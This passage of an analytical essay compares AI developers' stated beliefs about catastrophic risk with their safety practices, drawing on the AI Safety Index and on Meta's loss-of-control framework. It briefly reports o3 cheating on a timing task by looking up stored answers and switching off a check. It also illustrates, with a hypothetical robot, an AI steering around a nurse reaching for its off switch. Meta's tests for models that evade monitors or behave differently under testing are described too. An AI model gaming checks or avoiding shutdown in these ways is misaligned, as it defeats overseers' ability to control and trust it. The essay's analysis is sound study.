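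People with no stake in Mistral make similar arguments. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI developers with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead draw attention to possible future risks. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" and says the debate about it is doing harm.

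The largest developers' conduct also gives Mensch some support. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced in 2026 that they endorse the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. But these offers commit the companies to very little because, as the Future of Life Institute points out, each depends on competitors in several countries stopping at the same time, and none of the companies promised to go first.

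Cancelling a finished model is expensive, though, and hard to explain as marketing. Mensch can reply that a model too unsafe to release is itself a sign of negligence. But if OpenAI has been negligent with its agents, then agents can do real harm that nobody intended. The only disagreement left is about how large that harm could become, and a company's motive for giving a warning doesn't settle that.

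In his public remarks, Mensch gives little reason why the harm must stay small. The word "still" in "still science fiction" suggests that he is talking about timing, and a danger that is decades away may well deserve little money now. That argument gets weaker as his company advances. In October 2026 he said that Mistral was only months from catching up with the American leaders, according to Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026). He played down apocalyptic risks at the same time.

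### Whether his denial is sincere

Mensch's public positions all suit his company. He warns about American control of information, dependence on foreign suppliers and agents that misbehave, and Mistral sells a European model and systems for monitoring agents. The risks he denies would justify rules that Mistral would have to obey. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model days after release, citing national security. The Next Web reports that Mistral's new marketing chief thanked "Anthropic and the US government" for showing why Mistral was in such an interesting position.

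The view that models are tools is convenient for Mistral, but Mensch may hold it sincerely. Over a third of the researchers in Field's survey held the same view, and most of them had no company to defend. Mensch has described models as tools since Mistral's first release. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* announced a public discussion of AI's systemic risks, planned for June 2026, between Mensch and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known people warning about them.

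Mensch has made at least one admission that he might have avoided if his denial were purely strategic. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French commission of inquiry that current models can orchestrate cyberattacks and find software vulnerabilities. He claimed that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws as Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability. But these statements also helped his business, because he was arguing that the French army should not let Mythos scan its code.

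LeCun kept his views when he left Meta, but Mensch made all of these statements while running Mistral, so nobody has seen whether he would keep his views if his interests changed. Remarks from his time at Google DeepMind would be better evidence. Most likely, he sincerely doubts the extreme risks, and his company's interests encourage him to say so often and loudly. Evidence that Mistral privately tests its models for dangerous aims would count against his sincerity, but none is public.

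### Musk's warnings

Musk has put the chance of AI going bad at 10–20%, two to four times researchers' median estimate to AI Impacts for an extremely bad outcome. On April 28, 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Roytburg (2026) reports that he told the jury AI "could kill us all" and used *The Terminator* as an example of the bad outcome and *Star Trek* of the good one. He also said he expected AI to be smarter than any human as early as the next year.

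Warning about AI's dangers can also serve a developer's interests. The Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* (2026) explains that Musk was arguing that OpenAI had put profit ahead of its original mission to benefit humanity. That looks worse the more dangerous AI is. OpenAI described the lawsuit as an attempt to slow its growth and help xAI.

However, Musk was warning about AI before he had a stake in xAI. The trial centered on the moment when he and Altman united to protect humanity from AI, according to Jamaica Gleaner (2026). That was in 2015, eight years before Musk launched xAI. He has kept warning about AI while running a company that would gain from reassuring its customers. If persistence is the test, there is better evidence for Musk's sincerity than for Mensch's.

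### How the AI Safety Index works

The 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to June 3, mostly from what companies had published, and sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Seven reviewers then graded the companies, each covering only the domains that fitted their expertise and deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get the overall score. An A+ counts as 4.3, a C as 2.0, a D− as 0.7 and an F as zero.

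The table gives the overall results and the grades in four of the six domains.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | D+ |
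| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | C− | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | C− | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | D− |

Any average below 0.7 counts as an F, so xAI and Mistral both received Fs even though xAI scored about twice as high and missed a D− by only 0.05. Mistral's five domains other than information sharing must average roughly 0.2, so some reviewers gave it better than an F in at least one of them.

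The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed. With so few reviewers, one person can change a letter grade. For example, if four reviewers all give a domain a D−, the result is a D−, but if one gives an F instead, the average drops to 0.53 and the result is an F.

The reviewers are also not neutral about extreme risk. Stuart Russell, one of the seven, warned in February 2026 that the race between AI companies could lead to human extinction (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*). Another, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk. Mensch could reasonably suspect the panel of marking Mistral down for his opinions, but xAI also failed, even though Musk shares much of the reviewers' fear.

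### What Mistral and xAI test and publish

By June 2026, Mistral had not published a full safety framework, a set of rules stating which risks a company tests for, which results it counts as dangerous and what it will do about them. The reviewers asked Mistral to publish how it governs safety and to improve its weak results on safety benchmarks, standard tests that outsiders can run on a model. Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. European law still gives it some safety duties.

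Its F for risk assessment covers six practices:

- testing models for dangerous capabilities
- explaining how hard the testers tried to bring those capabilities out
- running controlled trials of how much a model helps people to do harm
- having independent experts review the safety tests
- giving outside testers access before release
- paying people who find security or safety faults

The reviewers judged what they could see, so a company that tests its models but keeps the results private would look much the same to them as one that runs no tests.

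Mistral has kept releasing open-weight models. It has also sold some closed models, which led critics to accuse it of abandoning openness, though Mensch insists that it remains committed, according to Fortune (2025). On October 6, 2026, the company unveiled the trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4, according to Lellouche (2026), in *Mistral relance la France dans la course à l'IA*. It released the weights later that month. The model made France third in the world in AI capability, behind the United States and China, according to Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*.

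Mensch's remarks about agents are more pressing with Large 4, which he told France Inter can run for hours on end, according to Journal du Net. A model that works for hours with tools is the kind of system he says companies must contain. Mistral offers monitoring to its business customers, but it cannot monitor or repair copies that people run on their own computers. Mistral may have tested Large 4 thoroughly for such faults before releasing it, but the index cannot show this because its evidence stops four months before the release.

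xAI publishes more than Mistral. It has a safety framework, which it has updated, and it tests its models for some dangerous capabilities. The reviewers still found serious gaps. xAI had no data on how well its models can do AI research, an ability that matters because such a model could help to build more powerful ones faster than people can check them. Its framework sets thresholds for danger, but no procedure connects a breach of these thresholds to the decision to release. So xAI could record a dangerous result, follow its own rules and release the model anyway.

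The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team or is still working on existential risk. However, xAI did not answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, so it may be doing work it hasn't disclosed. It fell from fourth place, with a D, in the previous edition (winter 2025) to seventh in summer 2026, although there is no sign that Musk had become less worried about AI.

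A worried leader may have several reasons to spend little on safety. In the spending example above, a developer that believes the risk of disaster is 15% spends about $50 million if it expects to lose $10 billion in one. If it counts only $500 million of those losses as its own, it spends $20 million. If delay also raises the total cost of each dollar of safety work to $10, its best budget is zero.

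Musk may also believe that xAI's approach avoids the danger. When he launched the company, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity because people are interesting. Someone who accepts this argument could fear every other developer's models and still think misalignment is easy to prevent in his own.

### How far the index grades beliefs

The index is a poor tool for comparing beliefs with practice, because it partly grades beliefs. Under information sharing, one indicator measures whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, and another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A third, under existential safety, checks for a published strategy against catastrophic risks, which a developer that thinks they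 are imaginary has no reason to write. In their advice to Mistral, the reviewers complain that its leaders play down such risks and sometimes dismiss them. Mensch's opinions therefore lower the same score that someone might use to measure how those opinions affect Mistral's practices.

If Mistral scored zero on all three of these indicators, full marks on them would raise its overall score by about 0.32, from 0.33 to 0.65. This rough calculation assumes that reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally. Each of the ten information sharing indicators would then determine a sixtieth of the overall score, and each of the four existential safety indicators a twenty-fourth.

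That equals xAI's score and is still an F. Grading beliefs could therefore explain the entire gap between Mistral and xAI, but not Mistral's failing grade. The reviewers were free to weight the indicators differently, so the true effect may be larger or smaller.

The risk assessment domain mostly avoids this problem because none of its indicators measures what leaders say. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ in it, xAI got a D−, and Mistral got an F. So Mistral, the skeptic's company, still does worse than xAI, but by the smallest step on the scale. The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so the gap between the two companies' scores may be tiny. Three Chinese companies also got an F.

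These grades also provide little information about misalignment in particular. Most of the six practices concern what people could do with a model, or security faults of any kind, so a developer that dismissed only misalignment could still do well on them. Mistral did badly even on the practices aimed at misuse, perhaps because it lacks money for testing or because it tests but doesn't publish its findings. Those results would also fit Mensch's comparison with a programming language, since someone who holds that view may think preventing misuse is the customer's job too.

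The current-harms grades depend less on what companies disclose, because they draw partly on benchmarks that outsiders run. Mistral and xAI are the only two companies with an F in this domain. But the grades also take military work into account, so a company can lose marks even if it tests its models carefully. Mistral and xAI both seek defense partnerships. In May 2026 Mensch rejected Pope Leo XIV's criticism of military AI, saying that Europe needs its own tools to deter rivals, according to RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism*.

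Another indicator in the domain is whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training. An open-weight developer can hardly do this, whatever its leaders believe. But Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open-weight models and each got a C−, so the business model alone does not explain Mistral's F.

### Money, size and business model

Mistral had much less money than its American competitors when the institute gathered its evidence, which may explain some of the gaps in Mistral's safety work. Controlled trials with human volunteers and long tests by outside experts are expensive. Much of the cost is the same for a company of any size, so a small developer must spend a larger share of its budget to run the same tests.

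Lack of money is a weaker explanation for Mistral's missing safety framework. A few people could write one in weeks, and xAI's example shows that a company can publish rules without committing itself to much. Mistral also announced in September 2026 that it had raised €3 billion, so if it continues without a framework, lack of money won't be a plausible reason. It may fear that published commitments would delay its releases or give critics something to hold against it, which are both competitive pressures. Or it may think a framework is pointless, which would amount to dismissing the risk.

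Mistral could also defend itself by pointing out that its models were weaker. In June 2026, according to The Next Web, Mensch wrote that Mistral did not yet own the best language models. If stronger models from other companies have passed careful tests, a weaker one will probably not cause a catastrophe, and a small developer can save money by relying on its competitors' testing. This is a reasonable argument for a company well behind the leaders, though a weaker model can still have faults that come from its own training. But Mensch undermined the argument by claiming that Mistral's models could find the same vulnerabilities as Mythos. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and could write working attacks on them without human guidance. If Mistral's models can do the same, they need careful testing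 too.

A lack of money explains xAI's grades even less well, given how much SpaceX, which owns xAI's chatbot Grok, could set aside for lawsuits. But even a rich company can have reason to rush, and xAI entered the market after OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A developer that is trying to catch up loses more from each month of testing.

Competition also affects the companies with the best grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approach a danger threshold, and some now make pausing depend on what competitors do. Leaders at several of these companies speak openly about extreme risks.

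Figures for safety spending would help to separate belief from these other causes, but few are available. None of the index's 37 indicators measures how much a company spends on safety or how many people work on it, and neither Mistral nor xAI appears to publish a safety budget. The institute's survey had a section on safety practices and teams, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Mistral and xAI did not, so they cannot be compared even on self-reported information, which the institute cannot verify.

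Published totals would also need a common definition. A company with 50 people who remove abusive images and one with 50 people who study whether models conceal their aims could both report a safety staff of 50. The useful figure would be the money and computing power a company devotes specifically to misalignment, as a share of what it devotes to training models. That would allow a fair comparison between Mistral and Anthropic despite their difference in size.

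Musk's company shows that a leader's alarm does not ensure safe practice, though alarm may still help. Altman, Amodei and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support a pause under some conditions, and their companies received the three best scores. But those companies also have some of the most capable models and a great deal of money, so they have more reason to test and more means to do it.

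Mistral differs from the other developers in its leader's beliefs, its wealth, its business model and the strength of its models. Its record alone therefore cannot show that dismissing a risk causes unsafe practice, even if its leader is wrong about the risk. A better test would be a developer whose leading skeptic left while its funding, products and competitors stayed much the same.

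## Meta before and after Yann LeCun

Meta comes close to providing the test case that Mistral cannot. Yann LeCun, the best-known skeptic at any large developer, was Meta's chief AI scientist for about twelve years before announcing in November 2025 that he was leaving. Five months later, Meta added loss of control to its safety rules for the first time. Whether his departure contributed to this change depends on how much say he had and what else changed at Meta in the same year.

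### Why LeCun expects machines to stay under control

LeCun says people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, not because they are intelligent. Machines did not evolve, so he argues that they will have only the objectives their builders give them. In his conversation with Manyika, he compares future AI systems to research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientist directing them, but says "we will still be their boss".

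He has much less faith in language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents. In the July 2025 talk that Digital Watch transcribed, he said such a model has no real objective. Its task comes from the user's prompt, which he called "a very weak specification" because the result depends entirely on the model's training. The Chinese finance site JRJ reported that he made a similar concession in Seoul in October 2026, saying that people can use the right prompt to get language models to break their safety rules, and that further training alone can hardly constrain them completely.

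Many worried researchers would agree. LeCun stays calm because he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence. In 2025 he said they fell short in reasoning, planning, lasting memory and understanding of the physical world. By October 2026 he accepted that AI could prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams, but pointed out that robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. Their trouble with physical tasks offers little protection against a system that acts through computers, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face.

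### How an objective-driven system chooses what to do

LeCun's alternative is objective-driven AI. Its core is a world model, a component that predicts how a situation will change if the system takes a certain action. The system works in five steps:

1. It forms an internal description of the current situation.
2. It considers possible plans, each a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the result of each plan.
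4. A task cost measures how far the predicted result is from the goal, and guardrail costs measure how badly it breaks each safety rule.
5. The system carries out the plan with the lowest total cost, and can repeat the process as the situation changes.

If ŝ is the predicted result of a plan, C the task cost, and G₁, G₂ and so on the guardrail costs, the system looks for the plan that minimizes

C(ŝ) + G₁(ŝ) + G₂(ŝ) + …

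Suppose a hospital robot has to take medicine to a ward. Its task penalty is the number of seconds the trip takes, and its one guardrail adds 10,000 times the predicted chance of hitting someone. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Task cost | Chance of hitting someone | Guardrail cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast down the corridor | 40 | 2% | 200 | 240 |
| Drive slowly down the corridor | 70 | 0.1% | 10 | 80 |
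| Take an empty service passage | 120 | 0% | 0 | 120 |

The robot drives slowly down the corridor. Without the guardrail it would drive fast.

This design has advantages over a language model. Engineers can read the safety rule, test it and change it without retraining the whole robot, and a passer-by cannot talk the robot out of it. The robot also checks the rule before it acts. By contrast, when METR told o3 not to cheat, the instruction was only text in the prompt, and o3 mostly ignored it.

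### Where the guardrails can fail

In this example the guardrail is one penalty among others, so a strong enough reason can outweigh it. If the medicine is urgent and the designers make each second count ten times as much, the total penalty is 400 + 200 = 600 for driving fast and 700 + 10 = 710 for driving slowly, so the robot now drives fast. LeCun's description suggests a stricter version, in which the system must stay within its guardrails however much the task is worth. For example, the designers could forbid any plan with more than a 0.5% chance of hitting someone. Urgency could then no longer justify exceeding that risk, but the limit would still cover only the harms that the designers thought of.

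Suppose the robot can get through in 50 seconds by pushing a drip stand out of the way, without touching anyone. The total cost is 50, so it pushes the stand and pulls out a patient's drip. The robot has obeyed its only guardrail and is still misaligned. The designers can add a rule about drip stands, but they would also need rules for many other things in the hospital. In the o3 case, the developers would have needed one rule against looking up the stored answer and another against switching off the step that the timing depended on.

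The off switch causes a similar problem. If a nurse reaches for the switch and the robot lets her stop it, the medicine never arrives, for a task penalty of, say, 1,000. If the robot steers around her and drives on slowly, the total penalty is about 80, so it steers around her. LeCun is right that nothing in the robot wants to survive or dominate, but it still gets a lower penalty by staying on. This is instrumental convergence in a system built to his design. Engineers could add a penalty for avoiding people who try to stop the robot, but they would have to define "avoiding" so that the robot does not simply choose routes where it meets no nurses.

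Even a perfect rule depends on the world model's predictions. LeCun's preferred type, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), learns a simplified description of a scene and makes its predictions within that description, because most details of the scene are unpredictable. LeCun compares this to the gas laws, which give the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. This is a sensible way to forecast, but a guardrail can react only to what the description contains. If the robot's description leaves out the thin tube between the drip and the patient, a rule about tubes will not help. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that May 2026 papers from LeCun's circle found that current world models remain brittle.

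These errors become more dangerous as the system considers more plans. Suppose the world model wrongly rates one in every 1,000 dangerous plans as harmless, and that its errors are independent. If the system examines ten dangerous plans, the chance that it misjudges at least one is about 1%. If it examines 10,000, the chance is over 99.99%. When a misjudged plan is also quicker than all the safe ones, the system will choose it because it looks like the best plan. A more powerful planner therefore needs a more accurate world model and more complete rules to be as safe as a weak one.

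### LeCun's replies

In the 2025 talk, LeCun said that choosing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem", though "not an infeasible problem either". In Seoul, he again said that it would not be simple but that engineers could do it.

LeCun expects gradual progress to leave time for repairs, since developers will build systems as clever as a rat or a cat before they build one as clever as a person. This is a good argument about faults that weak and strong systems share, such as the missing rule about drip stands. It is weaker for faults that appear only with greater ability, such as recognizing a test and behaving better during it, which a cat-level system will not do.

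LeCun also partly addresses the problem of wrong predictions. He thinks future systems should estimate how reliable each prediction is. A cautious robot could then avoid plans whose results it cannot foresee, although the estimates can also be wrong. But LeCun raises the idea to explain curiosity, and he advises the opposite of caution in uncertain cases. The system should "take the action, observe the result" and correct its model. Scientists learn this way, and it may do little harm in a laboratory, but a robot in a hospital corridor would need another rule for when not to experiment.

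In the 2025 talk he also used his comparison with aircraft to estimate the danger, saying that an AI system is about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner is to blow up. His interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries in the world, while AI is hardly regulated at all. LeCun answered that AI for medical diagnosis or driver assistance also needs careful testing and official approval, but that chatbots don't, because the risk of major harm from them is small.

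The comparison supports his view that engineering can make dangerous technology safe, but not the estimate, which was a forecast about systems that nobody had yet built. LeCun's engineers would also face a problem that aircraft engineers do not, because an AI that searches through thousands of plans could find one that its designers overlooked.

LeCun is therefore a skeptic about catastrophe but not a clear case of dismissal, because he expects the people who design AI systems to do the safety work as part of their job. But he told Forlini that believers in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, suffer from "paranoia" that leads them to make poor decisions at AI companies. He also called executives' talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That weakens his other complaint, that chief executives exaggerate the power of their products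 out of self-interest, because if the warnings are terrible marketing, the people who give them are more likely to mean them.

### Meta's rules while LeCun worked there

Meta (2025) published its first safety framework on February 3, 2025, nine months before LeCun announced his departure. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and in every threat scenario people used a model to do harm. Meta wrote that it wanted to focus on urgent dangers rather than "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. The framework mentioned deception by a model only as something that could make test results unreliable.

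A company that saw AI as a tool would write rules like these. But Meta promised more in the same document than a company that dismissed misalignment risk would need to. It said it would stop developing a model that made a catastrophic attack possible if it could not reduce the danger, and would not release a model that gave attackers significant help.

The promise had a good deal to do with an outside deadline. Meta had signed a set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from when Meta published its framework, notes that the deadline was a summit in Paris a week later and predicts that other companies will rush out frameworks too. The deadline can explain why Meta published a framework at all, while the beliefs of Meta's leaders may help to explain what they left out.

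LeCun probably did not decide how Meta built its AI products. "I don't build products," he said in July 2025, adding that nobody reported to him. He did research, mostly on projects lasting two or three years or longer, and had some input on long-term strategy. He used that influence to argue for releasing Meta's Llama models with open weights, although others argued for this too and the company had shared its software before he arrived. He thinks openness makes AI safer because more people can find faults. He also fears a future in which a handful of companies supply the AI assistants through which everyone sees the digital world. If his views made Meta less careful about misalignment, the effect was most likely in these open releases, because Meta cannot take back a model once its weights are public.

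Meta did test its models in these years. It built and released CyberSecEval, a set of tests for hacking ability, and under its framework, experts would attack models to find weaknesses once the models became good enough at relevant tasks. The winter 2025 AI Safety Index still gave Meta a D for risk assessment. According to Towards AI, LeCun later said that the company had "fudged" its benchmark scores by using different models for different tests. Those benchmarks measured ability, not safety, but outsiders have to trust Meta to report both accurately.

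### New leaders and a second framework

In June 2025 Meta made a deal worth over $14 billion with Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. By then Meta was spending billions on language models, which LeCun considered a distraction. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, attributes LeCun's departure to this disagreement over research, and safety does not seem to have been the reason.

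Meta dates the second version of its rules, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, to April 7, 2026. The table compares it with the first.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Main test of danger | The model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | The model would "substantially contribute" to one |
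| At the critical level | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| At the high level | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Who approves release | A leadership team | The chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk |

The second framework treats misalignment as a much more serious risk than the first does. In sharp contrast to LeCun's view, it assumes that if people lost control of a powerful system, "catastrophic harm would eventually materialize", because nobody could count on the system always working as intended.

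The new rules focus on two failures that could come before a loss of control. Meta might become unable to judge a model before release, for example because the model recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. Or Meta might become unable to monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring or learns to avoid it.

Meta first gives each model three fairly simple tasks: completing software work that would take a professional two hours or more, changing its score on a benchmark, and carrying out a second task that conflicts with its main one. The tests for the last two are designed to bring out the behavior. A model that succeeds at any of the three goes on to harder tests, such as doing the work of a senior research engineer at Meta or getting past a monitor unnoticed. If Meta cannot rule out with reasonable confidence that a model can evade detection, it treats the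 model as if it can.

Meta also measures how a model tends to behave, but its standards for this are low. For example, the framework requires a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and allows a score of up to 50% on a test of misaligned behavior by agents. Meta says it may revise both figures.

The change from "stop" to "develop with mitigations" makes less practical difference than the labels suggest. Under the first framework, Meta could resume work once it had found adequate safeguards, and it could move a model to a lower risk level if it identified a remaining obstacle to catastrophe. Under the second, it may continue only once it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. The second framework's test of danger is also stricter, because a model can meet it by contributing substantially to an attack, even if it isn't indispensable. Still, a plain commitment to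 stop is easier for outsiders to check than one that depends on Meta's judgment of what is acceptable.

The loss-of-control rules had required little of Meta by the time it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) reports that Muse Spark lacks the autonomy needed to pose such risks. Under the framework, Meta can release such a model without special safeguards against loss of control. The rules will matter more when a model fails the tests and Meta has to choose between delaying the release and changing the standard.

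### From D to D+

Meta's overall score in the AI Safety Index rose from 1.10 (D) in winter 2025 to 1.32 (D+) in summer 2026. The table gives its grades in five of the six domains. The winter 2025 grades are from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Domain | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C− |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
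| Existential safety | F | F |
| Current harms | D+ | D− |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. Meta would have placed fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai, which had been narrowly ahead of it, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

Meta's higher grade for safety frameworks is consistent with the new document, and the reviewers praised the company for describing risks in more detail. They called the loss-of-control rules a constructive attempt but judged the whole industry's efforts of this kind "entirely inadequate", which explains why Meta's grade for existential safety stayed at F. The drop in its grade for current harms is harder to interpret because the institute added two indicators to that domain, on serious incidents and military use.

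Part of Meta's improvement may have come from answering the institute's survey. Meta did not answer it for the winter edition, according to AllMind AI's *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, but did for the summer one. Answering the survey is one of the index's indicators. With the equal weights assumed for Mistral above, going from zero to full marks on that indicator would have raised Meta's overall score by about 0.07, a third of the total gain. The answers could also have raised Meta's scores in other domains by giving reviewers new evidence.

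### Whether changed beliefs explain the new rules

The people with the most power over Meta's AI seem to have become more worried, but the change began before LeCun left. In 2017, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible. In a July 2025 public letter, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Wang co-wrote a March 2025 paper that treats loss of control as one of the main dangers of advanced AI. Scale AI, his former company, helped create the MASK honesty test that Meta now uses.

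Wang's arrival is therefore a more plausible explanation for the new rules than LeCun's exit. Wang had authority that LeCun lacked, because Meta puts its chief AI officer in charge of the whole process of testing and safeguards. His views also fit the new rules.

Other companies made similar changes without replacing a skeptic. The summer index credits Google DeepMind, which kept the same chief executive, with adding misalignment to its framework. The Future of Life Institute also notes that five developers, including xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Meta's models were also becoming more capable, and a company can decide that the danger has grown without changing its mind about how AI works. In the spending example above, p rises whether the company changes its mind about how AI works or only decides that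 its models have become more dangerous.

An explanation from Meta would help separate these causes. Meta promises in the framework to justify each change in a log, but the entry on loss of control records only that Meta added it. Employees who know more may hesitate to speak because of a non-disparagement agreement, which the index's reviewers criticized Meta for enforcing. Most likely, law and industry practice pushed Meta to write something about loss of control, and Wang's beliefs influenced how much it wrote. LeCun's departure by itself probably explains very little.

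### AMI Labs

LeCun has more authority at AMI Labs, the Paris company he launched in January 2026 to develop world models, than he had at Meta. He is its executive chairman and sets its scientific direction, while Alex LeBrun, a former colleague from Meta, runs it day to day. Tech Times puts its funding at $1.03 billion. The company plans to begin with health care, robotics, wearable devices and industrial automation, where a wrong prediction can injure someone.

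AMI Labs does not appear to have published a safety framework or any guardrail tests, and the AI Safety Index does not grade it. For now, this is weak evidence about LeCun's beliefs, because the company may have nothing to test that could do much harm. In early 2026, LeBrun expected to need about a year before any of the technology was ready for a product.

Becher reports that the company also intends to release open-source tools, which could undo one of the design's main strengths. If guardrails are separate cost functions that an engineer can read and adjust, anyone who downloads the complete system can delete them. LeCun could answer that open release lets thousands of people find the missing rules, but those people could not make other users install the corrections.

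AMI's first product will be better evidence of whether LeCun acts on his beliefs about safety than anything he did at Meta. He says that safety depends on finding the right guardrails, which will take serious engineering. A company that believed this would test its guardrails before selling a robot controller to a hospital, and AMI has a billion dollars to pay for the testing.

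## What Chinese AI developers believe and do

The heads of China's leading AI developers seldom speak in public, unlike LeCun, Mensch and Musk, who have explained at length what they think of AI's dangers. Nobody appears to have published a representative survey of the Chinese companies' employees either. The remaining evidence is a poll of students, the speeches of prominent scientists, and what the companies promise, test and publish.

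### A poll of students

The closest substitute for a survey of developers is a survey of students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the two most prestigious in China. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) report the answers of 1,028 students, about half from each university, surveyed in April 2024. The table leaves out students who were neutral or unsure.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
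|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm for society | 80% | 7% |
| The Chinese government should regulate AI | 85% | 6% |
| AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% | 64% |
| AI will one day be more intelligent than humans | 50% | 33% |
| The world should pause large-scale AI development for at least six months | 35% | 43% |
| AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States | 26% | 61% |

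The students also ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults put AI last in a similar poll, so this ranking is not unique to China.

Some students may see no threat because they doubt that AI will ever be more intelligent than people. But almost twice as many students rejected the threat as had that doubt, so at least 31% of respondents saw no threat without denying that AI would overtake people. These students come closest to dismissing misalignment, though some may think the danger is distant or expect the government to deal with it. At least 49% of respondents both rejected the threat and wanted the state to regulate AI. Mensch uses his doubts about catastrophe to argue against strict rules, but many of these students evidently shared his doubts and still wanted rules.

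Students are a weak proxy for developers. Corvino and Li recruited them through online forums open to anyone at the two universities, so most of them had probably never trained a model. The poll also took place nine months before DeepSeek released its R1 model, which showed that China was much closer to the leading American developers than many people had thought. Respondents had to give their ID on WeChat, China's main messaging app, to collect a payment of up to 20 yuan ($2.80), and some may have given the answers they thought the authorities wanted. Corvino and Li think this problem mainly affected the questions about regulation and the United States.

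They also cite a poll by the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing, whose respondents were closer to the profession: students and scholars in AI-related fields. Of these, 76% thought "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level, was possible, but most did not expect it before 2050.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Chinese statements about AI are easy to misread. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, a newsletter's account of a Chinese report, translates *anquan* as "safety/security". A company's *anquan* team may fight hackers, protect customers' data, remove politically forbidden text or study whether models deceive their developers.

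CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, and the company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before it answers. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that 6% of these reasoning processes involved "sensitive categories", which the testers called a new type of content security risk. This research was more likely about forbidden content than about a model's hidden aims, though an English reader could take it for the latter.

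Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has argued that "China cares about the same AI safety risks as us". Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* objects that a substantial part of the official safety tests measures whether models agree with the Communist Party's definition of safety. Chinese policy has also long called for AI to be "controllable", but DigiChina's *Forum* explains that this can refer to political control, protection against hackers or a preference for Chinese technology.

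### Scientists who warn of losing control

Other statements are clearly about misalignment. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction and that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Zeng was also one of the seven reviewers who graded companies for the AI Safety Index.

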